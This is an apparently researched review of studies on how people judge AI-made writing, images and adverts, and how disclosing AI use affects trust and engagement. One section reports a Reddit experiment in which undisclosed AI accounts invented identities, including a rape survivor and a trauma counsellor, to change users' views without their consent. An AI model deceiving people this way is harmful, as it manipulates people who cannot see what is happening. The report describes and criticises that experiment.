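Reviewers who mentioned AI also complained more about shallow content, by 0.90 standard deviations, and about poor presentation, by 0.78. As in the art study, cause and effect are unclear, since disappointment may have made buyers suspicious, or suspicion may have made them judge the book more harshly. The study measured suspicion only in critical reviews, and many people who suspect AI never write a review, so the 4.4% shows only how often visible critics raised the subject. The share of all readers who had doubts could be higher or lower. Star ratings can hide such doubts from other buyers. The book with the most accusations averaged 4.1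 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

### Overconfidence

People who believe they can easily recognise AI may take their lack of suspicion as evidence that a person made something. This confidence can be misplaced, as it was for the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' article test. Chen and colleagues report that in Miller and colleagues' 2023 study of faces, the people who made the most mistakes were the most confident. If they were misreading the signs of an AI face, seeing more of those signs would have made them both more confident and more often wrong.

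However, people don't always overestimate how well they will do. Viewers in Xue and colleagues' video test couldn't predict how they would rank, but they expected scores close to the actual average, so they had a good idea of how hard the task would be.

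## Why does AI-made content do well when its source is hidden?

People rate work lower when they know AI made it, and AI content that nobody suspects avoids those lower ratings. That could explain why it does as well as human content, but not why it did better in several studies. The largest of these studies covers LinkedIn.

### Engagement on LinkedIn

For *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) collected 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 authors between June 2025 and February 2026. They scored each post from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated) with EditLens, a downloadable detector from Pangram. They measured engagement as the number of reactions and comments.

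The main analysis compared each post with other posts by the same author, using 559,149 posts by the 106,968 people who had at least two. This removes lasting differences between authors, such as fame or occupation. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's average received 1.5% more engagement. In the fitted model, the AI score enters like this:

log(1 + engagement) = 0.152 × AI score + terms for the author, audience size, month and weekday

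If the relation holds over the whole scale, a post scoring 1 would get about 16% more engagement than a post scoring 0 (e^0.152 = 1.164). But few posts differ that much. The middle half scored between 0.414 and 0.594, and a post at the top of that range would get only about 2.8% more engagement than one at the bottom, or roughly two extra reactions or comments on a typical post, which had 76. Even posts from before ChatGPT averaged 0.390, so the score is better for comparing posts' AI use than for measuring how much AI each post used.

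The result also holds only when comparing posts by the same author. People whose posts had a higher average AI score did not get more engagement overall. With audience size held constant, an average score 0.1 higher was associated with about 3.5% fewer reactions and 13.5% more comments.

#### Longer posts and fewer links

Wu and colleagues then asked which features of AI-assisted posts could account for the extra engagement. In a mediation analysis, they multiplied how much each feature changes with the AI score by how much engagement changes with that feature. For example, the coefficient linking the AI score to post length (in logs) is about 0.30, and the one linking length to engagement is 0.31. The product is about 0.09, or 60% of the total association between the AI score and engagement (0.152).

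| Features | Difference in a post with a 0.1 higher AI score | Share of the association |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0% more words | 59.9% |
| Links | 11.9% less likely to contain one | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | More requests, fewer closing questions | 4.8% |
| Hashtags, emoji and bulleted lines | Fewer hashtags, more emoji and bullets | −3.2% |
| Sentiment | Slightly less positive | −3.1% |

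The ten features account for 92.4% of the association between AI scores and engagement, and 72.4% of the association with comments. Two posts by the same person with the same length, links and other features would therefore get nearly the same engagement, whatever their AI scores. The advantage seems to come much more from the posts' format than from any special appeal of AI prose. LinkedIn may also show fewer people the posts that contain links, since links take users off the site. If so, part of the advantage would come from the platform's ranking rather than readers' preferences.

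The exact percentage depends on which features the model includes. When Wu and colleagues held only length and links constant, about 22% of the association remained.

Requests for engagement are rare, so they add little to total engagement, but posts that asked for comments got about 60% more than the same author's other posts. One post promised to send something to anyone who commented "TRUST". People who comment for that reason haven't necessarily enjoyed the post, so engagement is a poor measure of quality.

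#### What an observational study cannot show

People chose which posts to write with AI, so Wu and colleagues can't tell whether AI caused the extra engagement. Someone announcing a new job might write a long post, polish it with a chatbot and receive congratulations that have nothing to do with the length or the polish. The mediation analysis has the same weakness, because length may partly reflect how important the news was. The detector might also give higher scores to long posts without links even when a person wrote them.

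The sample may also have affected the results. For each author, the researchers retrieved posts that the author had published, commented on or reacted to. This probably over-represents posts that got a response, and only 1.2% of the posts had no reactions or comments.

Wu and colleagues also compared the first and second halves of 44,936 authors' posting periods. Engagement per post rose by 5.6% among authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1, and fell by 6.4% among those whose score fell by at least that much. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that adopting AI increases engagement. But the two groups were nearly equal in size, and their scores changed by nearly the same amount. The average went from 0.412 to 0.579 among the 6,616 authors whose scores rose, and from 0.580 to 0.414 among the 6,314 whose scores fell. If many people had been adopting AI, the first group should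 have been clearly larger. The typical author had only seven posts, so much of the change in scores may be chance variation between posts.

The evidence that AI makes people post more is similarly mixed. Authors whose scores rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half, but those whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often. A study that randomly gave some LinkedIn users an AI writing tool could settle both points. It could also test whether the advantage remains when AI use is disclosed, since Carney, Riveros and Tully found that AI labels reduced engagement on TikTok.

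### Blind comparisons of writing

Experiments where people rate texts without knowing the true author can separate the appeal of the writing from the size of the author's audience. In an early example, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. Non-expert readers rated the imitations higher than real poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real ones for incoherence. The model is now obsolete, but the same explanation could apply to newer ones.

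Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University found a similar preference for AI-written short stories in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. The researchers told participants, truthfully or not, which kind they were reading. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, though it says participants read all six.

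Participants rated stories higher when they thought a person had written them, whether or not that was true. AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). An undisclosed AI story can therefore benefit from both its own appeal and the credit readers give to human authors.

In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. If half took part in each, 40% is too low to be chance. Those readers probably noticed a difference between the stories but mistook the AI story for the human one, perhaps because people tend to credit work they like to a human.

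Three stories of each kind are too few to show that ChatGPT writes better fiction than people do, because another three human stories might have won. But well-known authors can lose such contests too. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes an informal test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence, in which 964 people voted on eight very short stories. Lawrence and three other published novelists, including Robin Hobb, wrote the human entries. The AI stories were rated higher on average and one came first, though such a short length doesn't suit every novelist.

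#### Expert readers and fine-tuned models

Trained writers are harder to please, but their preference depends on how the model was prepared. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, almost all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, using the same 20 sample passages and style description for each author. The writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing that some were AI-generated, and never judged their own.

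In this first test, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors by training it further on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage it would later have to imitate. They cut the books into short passages, had a model describe the content of each, and trained GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. Experts preferred the fine-tuned model's passage in 62% of cases.

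Both percentages come from majority votes of three experts, and majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) instead analysed individual judgments and added a larger group of 516 college-educated general readers. The figures below for prompted models are converted from the paper's published odds ratios.

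| How often readers chose the AI passage | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, for quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, for quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, for closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, for closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The two sets of results agree, because if each expert has a 58% chance of preferring the AI passage and they judge independently, a majority of three will prefer it 62% of the time. The published odds ratios make the preference look much stronger. The ratio for general readers judging the fine-tuned model's style is 16.65. It divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so picking the AI passage four times out of five gives a ratio of 16 (4 divided by 1/4).

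The experts objected partly to recognisable AI style. Among the prompted passages, they were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more AI-like, whereas general readers showed little or no such tendency. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés and other measured features of style explained 16.4% of the link between detectability and experts' preferences, so most of that link remains unexplained.

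General readers usually justified their choices by a passage's flow and clarity. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which probably favours the clarity that general readers like. But general readers' tastes varied widely. Their agreement on the quality of prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A 57% average therefore doesn't mean most of these readers shared a taste for AI prose.

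These passages were short imitations, so the results are weak evidence about plot or character over a whole book. The human writers were also imitating someone else's style, and the famous authors did not compete. On the other hand, all the models date from 2024, and fine-tuning one on an author's works and using it cost a median of only $81. Even readers who are unsure of the source don't always prefer AI text. Wang and colleagues report only that people do not always prefer human-written text, particularly when they can't clearly identify who wrote it.

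### Advertising

Advertisers can count clicks, a more direct measure of success than ratings. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied adverts that ran between June and August 2023 on Taboola, a platform that places adverts on sites such as MSN and USA Today. During that period, Taboola released a free tool that made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. Viewers were not told when an advert used it.

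The researchers focused on 4,633 "sibling" adverts. Siblings came from the same advertiser and campaign, started on the same day and promoted the same product, but some had AI pictures and others had human-made ones. Overall, people clicked on the adverts with AI pictures 0.76% of the time and on the others 0.65% of the time, a relative difference of about 17%.

This difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings with each other. AI pictures then drew an estimated 7% fewer clicks, with a 95% interval from 19% fewer to 6% more. The higher total therefore probably came from the campaigns that showed AI pictures most, which would have drawn more clicks anyway.

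Exner and colleagues found that AI pictures in adverts got more clicks than human-made ones only when they did not look artificial. When people judged whether the adverts looked AI-generated, they rated more than 45% of those with AI pictures as definitely or likely human-made. Strong colours made people suspect AI. Large faces and attractive images made them think a picture was human-made, although both were more common in AI pictures.

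Viewers may avoid adverts that look artificial because they dislike AI, or because natural-looking pictures are better pictures. It is hard to tell which, since the researchers could not randomly assign how artificial an advert looked. Advertisers also picked from several AI versions, so the results describe AI pictures that a person had selected. Stable Diffusion 2 is long out of date. According to a study summary from the Technical University of Munich, newer models produce more human-looking pictures, but these still vary in how artificial they seem.

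#### Adverts with AI use disclosed

A second group of researchers, from New York University and Emory University, did find an overall gain. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) reports that adverts made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than adverts made by human experts. The figure comes from a field study on Google's display network, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Having AI modify an expert's advert brought no significant gain, perhaps because the existing design left the AI little freedom.

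Disclosing the AI use reduced clicks by 31.5%. If that reduction applied to an advert with the full 19% advantage, the advert would get about 18% fewer clicks than the human-made version (1.19 × 0.685 = 0.815). An advertiser would then do better with the human-made advert, before counting production costs.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports similar evidence from the laboratory. In its first study, 400 participants were about equally likely to prefer AI and human adverts aimed at particular personality traits (51.1% and 48.9%). In the second, which used general principles of persuasion, participants preferred the AI adverts 59.1% of the time. Preference for the AI adverts was 21.2 percentage points lower among participants who correctly recognised their origin. This is weaker evidence than a disclosure experiment would provide, because people may have looked for signs of AI in adverts they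 already disliked.

#### Where human adverts still win

AI adverts can fail even when their source is hidden. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a test with the market research firm Ipsos, in which 3,000 Americans viewed adverts for ten brands, including Cheerios, Visa and H&M. Each brand had an existing advert from before 2021 and a new one that AI conceived and produced from the same brief.

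Only 13% of people who saw an AI advert were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, and the same share of people who saw a human advert thought this too. Yet on Ipsos's measures of likely short-term sales, the human adverts averaged 11 points above the benchmark and the AI adverts 5 points below it. AI did best with simple briefs about a product and worse when the advert needed a story, emotion or a point of view.

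This result may differ from the click studies because the human-made adverts were better. Major brands spend heavily on their campaigns, while many Taboola adverts are routine pictures with a caption. Some viewers may also have remembered the older adverts, which could have raised those adverts' scores. The test covered only ten pairs, so one or two exceptional campaigns could have changed the average considerably. It also predicted sales rather than measuring them.

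### Volume, emotion and ranking in social feeds

An account on a social platform can do well from a few hits even if its average post isn't good, and AI makes it easy to produce many posts. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the median LinkedIn post had 76 reactions and comments, but the top 1% had at least 5,074. If each post had an independent 1% chance of becoming that kind of hit, someone who published ten posts would have about a 10% chance of at least one hit, and someone who published 300 would have about a 95% chance.

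Ranking by engagement makes this strategy more effective. A platform predicts which posts people will react to and shows those posts to more users, including users who don't follow the account. Emotional pictures draw quick reactions, so they are likely to rank well. The ranking system can promote a picture without identifying it as AI-made, and even a comment complaining that the picture is fake may count as engagement.

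In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Typical pictures showed sad or proud people with things they had supposedly made, such as cakes and wood carvings, often with a caption asking for praise. Many commenters congratulated the makers and seemed unaware that these people weren't real.

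Some pages sent their audiences to low-quality websites full of adverts. Others tried to sell products that didn't exist or to obtain personal details. A third group had no obvious scheme beyond gaining followers. Several pages shared administrators, who could repeat a successful format across all of them. One post with an AI image had 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

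Facebook also showed users more posts from accounts they didn't follow. By its own figures, these rose from 8% of what users saw in their feeds in 2021 to 24% in 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the ranking system promoted AI images because people were likely to engage with them, but they could not test this directly because outsiders can't see how the system scores a post. They also chose pages that were already posting AI images and did not compare them with a matched group of pages posting photographs. Their study therefore shows how AI images can reach millions of people, but not whether they do better than real photographs with the same captions.

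### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

The clearest test of hidden AI persuasion on a real platform took place in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. The experiment was controversial because the community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments and nobody there had agreed to take part.

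The researchers tested three kinds of comments, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some responded only to the text of the post. Others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For the third kind, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that the personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the ordinary ones 17%, and those imitating successful comments 9%, compared with about 3% for human users. Personalisation added almost nothing, so these models did not seem to need personal information to persuade people. The paper also reports that no user had raised the possibility that AI wrote the comments.

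The comparison with human users overstates AI's advantage over a person who tries equally hard, because ordinary users comment for fun and often write only a few lines. Some AI comments also invented personal experience. Accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a human liar could gain the same kind of credibility. The experiment had no group of users who knew they were reading AI comments, so it can't show how much of the success depended on secrecy.

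#### The objections and the reply

After the researchers told the community's moderators about the experiment, the moderators filed a complaint with the university and made the experiment public in April 2025. They objected that the researchers had psychologically manipulated people without their consent, sometimes on painful subjects, and had inferred personal details from their posts. They also said the team had switched from the arguments its ethics committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The moderators noted that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using existing posts from the same community, without experimenting on its members. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts.

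The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, because people who knew about the AI accounts would have behaved differently. They said they had read every comment before posting it to prevent harm. They argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, since malicious groups could already use the same methods in secret and the public needed to know how well those methods worked.

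Secrecy can be scientifically necessary, but studies that require it usually tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Here, people learned of the experiment from a public announcement, months after some of the conversations. Checking comments for harmful language also did not address the false identities. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher and said it would review such projects more strictly. The team decided not to publish the results.

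## What does admitting AI use do to trust in the person or organisation?

People tend to trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, even when the work is the same. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less when the designer disclosed it.

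Trust also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. Schilke and Reimann write in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that a positive view of technology made the drop only slightly smaller. Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output.

The drop in trust is probably the net result of two reactions. An audience may trust someone more for admitting AI use, but it also dislikes the AI use itself. If honesty raised trust a lot, voluntary admissions should do much less harm than mandatory ones, because following a rule is weak evidence of honesty. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, notes that trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. This suggests that honesty raises trust too little to make up for the AI use, though trust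 may have fallen by different amounts in the two cases.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use, for example with a detector, than after either kind of disclosure. Someone who is exposed gets no credit for honesty and may also look deceptive. Who reveals the AI use may also matter. *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychologcial Mechanisms and User Responses* (Choi and Zo, 2026) found, in preliminary results from 60 people, that trust fell more and people felt more betrayed when other users revealed the AI use than when the system did.

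### Why would honesty cost trust?

Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that AI use makes work seem less legitimate, meaning less proper for the setting. People expect a professor to read the essays and a designer to do the designing. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), they divide legitimacy into three judgments: whether the behaviour is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether they are being authentic. They propose that people first notice that using AI is unusual, which makes them question the person's commitment and authenticity.

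In one experiment, 94 Americans were asked to imagine working in a warehouse and shown a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. The others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 0.43 (95% interval about 0.04 to 0.82). A random person from the second group would trust the director more than a random person from the first about 63% of the time. Participants who knew about ChatGPT also found the director less typical, less committed and less authentic.

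The experiment can't confirm the proposed order of these judgments, as Schilke and Reimann acknowledge. Participants gave all the ratings after reading the letter, so someone annoyed by the use of ChatGPT may have marked the director down on everything. People also particularly expect personal attention in a dismissal letter, so the drop might be smaller for a routine memo.

The director may have received a little credit for honesty. Trust fell by 0.43 points overall, but in a separate analysis, lower perceived commitment alone accounted for a fall of 0.63 points. Among participants who thought the director equally committed, those who knew about ChatGPT therefore trusted the director about 0.2 points more. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance.

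Schilke and Reimann also asked 130 people about a human resources manager who says she uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate and 54 did not. The written objections matched the three judgments, but this is weaker support for the theory because the questions partly suggested the answers. For example, one question asked how the manager's conduct might fall short of being right and "sincere", and the researchers then measured how much the answers were about authenticity.

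### Does a good reputation protect a creator?

An established artist who admits using AI might get the benefit of the doubt, or might face higher standards because the audience pays for that artist's originality. Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested these possibilities by playing participants the same short piece of video game music. They told some that the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. They also told some in each group that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

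Disclosing AI use damaged the reputations of both Zimmer and a student composer, according to *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026). Zimmer's fame helped only by earning him more credit for the work, because participants assumed he had relied less on AI than the student had. Florida International University's *AI may boost productivity but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* describes the drops in prestige and perceived creative competence as substantial.

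An existing relationship with the audience may protect trust more than fame does. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites research in which a brand's existing followers reacted less badly to AI disclosure than people with no connection to the brand. Schilke and Reimann say that their research concerns people who barely know the person they are judging, so the penalty could be different between friends or long-standing colleagues. Zhu and Molnar's email experiment found lower ratings even for a close friend's AI-written message, but its participants only imagined the friend.

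In a second experiment by Carnevale and colleagues, all participants read about an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. Depending on the version, the employee admitted using AI for creative work, admitted using it only for tasks such as scheduling, said they avoided AI and that creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences, or said nothing about AI. Disclosing AI use harmed the employee's reputation. Denying it brought no benefit, as participants rated the silent employee at least as highly as the one who rejected AI.

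### Fewer likes on TikTok

Most of these experiments use imagined situations, but in *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) compared responses to real TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. A later version of the study adds eight preregistered experiments (planned in full before data collection). According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* (2026), the TikTok data covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with a disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

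These are averages over everyone who saw the posts, including people who didn't notice the disclosure. If only half of viewers noticed it, the fall among those who did would be about 15%. But creators decide which posts to make with AI, and a platform may show labelled posts to fewer people, so the disclosure may not have caused all of the fall. The experiments avoid these problems because the researchers controlled who saw a disclosure.

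Carney and colleagues attribute the fall to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond people feel with someone they follow. Science Says reports that people felt 14.5% less connected to creators who disclosed AI use and thought those creators had put in 15.6% less effort. Lower perceived effort explained part of the weaker connection.

If so, a disclosure that suggests more effort should do less harm. The researchers tested this with a notice that mentioned Photoshop's neural filters, which are AI editing tools that seem to need some skill. Participants perceived more effort than with a general AI label, and the loss of connection disappeared.

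#### Effort, quality or dislike of AI?

Carney and colleagues reject the alternative explanations that viewers think AI posts are worse, dislike anything made with AI, or are generally wary of artificial content. The Photoshop result is evidence against a general dislike of AI, because the neural filters are AI too. But mentioning Photoshop also suggests that a person did most of the work, so participants may have been reacting to a smaller role for AI rather than to greater effort. A cleaner test would describe the same use of AI each time and change only how long the creator spent on the post.

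Perceived effort also seems to matter in creative partnerships. McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* reports three experiments and a field survey comparing people who worked with AI to people who worked with another human. Ratings of the work did not reliably differ, but people judged the creators who had used AI more harshly and thought they had put in less effort. Having help can't explain the harsher judgments, since everyone had a partner.

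However, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rated creative writing itself lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped with it, and that lower perceived authenticity accounted for the effect. The results may differ partly because this study compared AI use with a single human author. Readers may value a story partly as one person's account of the world, and a story by two people would already have lost some of that value. Readers may not be able to fully separate the quality of fiction or poetry from what they believe about its author.

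If the bond with the creator matters, disclosure should also damage personal or emotional posts more than factual ones. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* tested this in two experiments, in which 325 and 371 people viewed Instagram profiles labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Engagement fell for both kinds of AI content, most sharply for emotional content, according to *AI labels reduce social media engagement* (Sørensen).

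People can feel connected to something they know is artificial. Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes participants who knew that an influencer was AI-generated but still responded to her in social terms, such as whether she seemed to understand them. Disclosure may do the most harm when it contradicts what followers had assumed about someone. An openly artificial influencer avoids that contradiction.

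Several studies found no fall in engagement. Sherlock Communications cites a 2025 experiment with 911 participants in which AI labels did not significantly change how likely people were to like, comment or share. An experiment of that size could easily miss a 7% change that the study of a million TikTok posts could detect. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study in which disclosure raised engagement with short videos but lowered their perceived quality. Curiosity could explain the higher engagement, since people may click on an AI video to see how good it is. For adverts, TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports no decline in performance among 900 Americans under any of four kinds of label, whereas the Google field study found a large fall in clicks.

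### What news audiences ask for and how they react

Most people say they want disclosure. Sherlock Communications cites a 2025 Ipsos survey across 30 countries in which 79% agreed that companies using AI should have to disclose it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76% of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-made content from human-made content, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could do so themselves. These questions were about companies and content in general, so opinions about news outlets may differ.

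Audiences tend to trust news outlets less when the outlets disclose AI use. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports on tests of different newsroom disclosures. Some explained why and how the journalists had used AI and whether a person had checked the result, but learning about the AI use affected people more than these reassurances did.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested whether detail makes disclosure more or less damaging. It used political and lifestyle stories with low or high AI involvement, and gave them no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. LeeYouk reports that participants preferred the detailed disclosure, but that it lowered trust and subscriptions. It also made people check sources more often.

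People can want AI use to be disclosed and still lose trust in those who disclose it. Similarly, shoppers who want sugar content printed on a packet may buy less of the product once they can read it. Surveys show that people want disclosure, but a publisher can't assume from this that readers will reward openness.

Researchers also need to specify what people are trusting. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI-generated images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. They found the more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and engagement did not fall. This result is about trust in the label, which can rise while trust in the publisher falls.

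The reason an outlet gives for using AI also matters. In an experiment with 1,171 people, Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, found that AI-generated news images reduced trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whatever the disclosure said. People responded better when the outlet said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave no reason. This fits the idea of legitimacy, since protecting victims is a proper reason for not showing a photograph.

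Readers may be right to lower their trust. In an experiment, both groups see the same text, so its quality can't justify the drop. Outside experiments, however, AI use may be a sign that nobody checked the facts. In the newspaper audit described earlier, made-up claims were far more common in articles classed as AI-generated. A reader who knows nothing else about an outlet can reasonably trust it somewhat less, but this is unfair to an outlet that uses AI and checks its work carefully.

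### The incentive to stay silent

For someone who has used AI, the best outcome for trust is to say nothing and go unnoticed. Disclosure is worse, and exposure is worse still. If disclosure costs D in trust, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is p, silence costs p × E on average. Staying silent is therefore better for the sender when:

p < D / E

If being exposed reduces trust twice as much as disclosing AI use, staying silent preserves more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure reduces trust five times as much, the chance must be below 20%. The experiments don't provide a reliable value for this ratio, but the chance of exposure is often low. Zhu and Molnar's participants barely suspected AI when nobody mentioned it, and almost none of the AI-flagged newspaper articles that researchers checked had a disclosure.

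Many people seem to act on this incentive. Carnevale cites a 2025 workplace survey in which nearly half of employees hid their use of AI tools, often because they feared others would think they were cutting corners. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed small AI edits to magazine images, and worried that a label would make people assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past.

In theory, people who don't use AI could remove the advantage of silence by saying so. If this earned them trust, most would do it, and audiences would start to suspect anyone who said nothing. Economists call this unravelling. It may not begin, because in Carnevale and colleagues' second experiment the employee who rejected AI gained no advantage over the silent one. Audiences also usually can't check whether someone avoided AI, so AI users could make the same claim.

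Disclosure penalises honest AI users, while dishonest ones avoid the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann warn that a disclosure rule without enforcement would have the same effect, because only the people who comply would lose trust. They recommend combining any such rule with strict enforcement. However, enforcement through AI detectors could wrongly flag people who have nothing to disclose.

#### Could disclosure become less costly?

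People who publish often are more likely to be caught using AI without disclosing it. Someone who posts every week, with a 1% chance of exposure each time, has about a 41% chance of being exposed at least once in a year. A newspaper or a professional designer therefore has more reason to disclose than a person sending a single cover letter. Schilke and Reimann conclude that disclosing AI use may be the better policy at work, even though it lowers trust.

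Automatic labels disclose AI use whether or not the sender chooses to. If platforms labelled nearly all AI content, senders would no longer gain an advantage by staying silent. Choi and Zo's early results suggest that such labels would also do less damage than exposure by other users. But the platforms labelled only a third of the deepfakes in the summer 2026 audit, so creators who disclose still compete with many who don't.

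Disclosure could damage trust less if it described what the person did. The evidence for this seems contradictory. Signalling effort removed the loss of connection in the TikTok researchers' experiment, whereas Schilke and Reimann found that mentioning human review did not prevent a loss of trust. Part of the explanation is that wording can be compared with either a plain AI label or no label. People who must disclose benefit from any wording that does better than a plain label, but people who are free to say nothing have a reason to disclose only if the wording does as well as silence, which few of the tested versions did.

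More detailed credits may help audiences without increasing their trust. LeeYouk built a system in which creators mark the AI-generated parts of an image and explain why they used AI, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers on images related to the US-Iran conflict. Creators said it helped them explain their decisions. Viewers used the information, but even those who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the image showed. Creators can also easily invent claims about how many hours they worked, so audiences might learn to ignore such claims if every AI post included one.

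The loss of trust may also shrink as AI use becomes normal. In Schilke and Reimann's theory, people question someone's commitment and authenticity because using AI seems unusual. Once it seems ordinary, they may stop doing so, even if they would still object on reflection. Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers could speed this up by treating AI use as accepted and legitimate.

So far, evidence for such a change is limited. Frequent AI users also penalised disclosure in the 2025 experiments, so personal familiarity isn't enough. They may see their own use as sensible and other people's as lazy. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, a large field experiment, gives more support. Realistic virtual influencers disclosed as AI put off most consumers, but people who had interacted with virtual influencers before engaged more with these realistic ones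 than with less human-like ones. However, those people may have liked virtual influencers from the start. The change may be slower in creative writing, because the penalty there persisted through several attempts to reduce it.

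## Do AI labels change what people believe and share?

People who learn that a sender used AI can trust the sender less and still believe what the sender posted. In most experiments, an AI label makes people slightly more doubtful of a picture, headline or news report. Labels have done little to stop AI-written arguments from changing people's views, and their effect on sharing is less clear than their effect on belief.

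### Labels on misleading images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each. Every post contained an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting New York police officers during an arrest. Some participants saw the post alone, and others saw it with a small label below the image. All participants first said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its claim.

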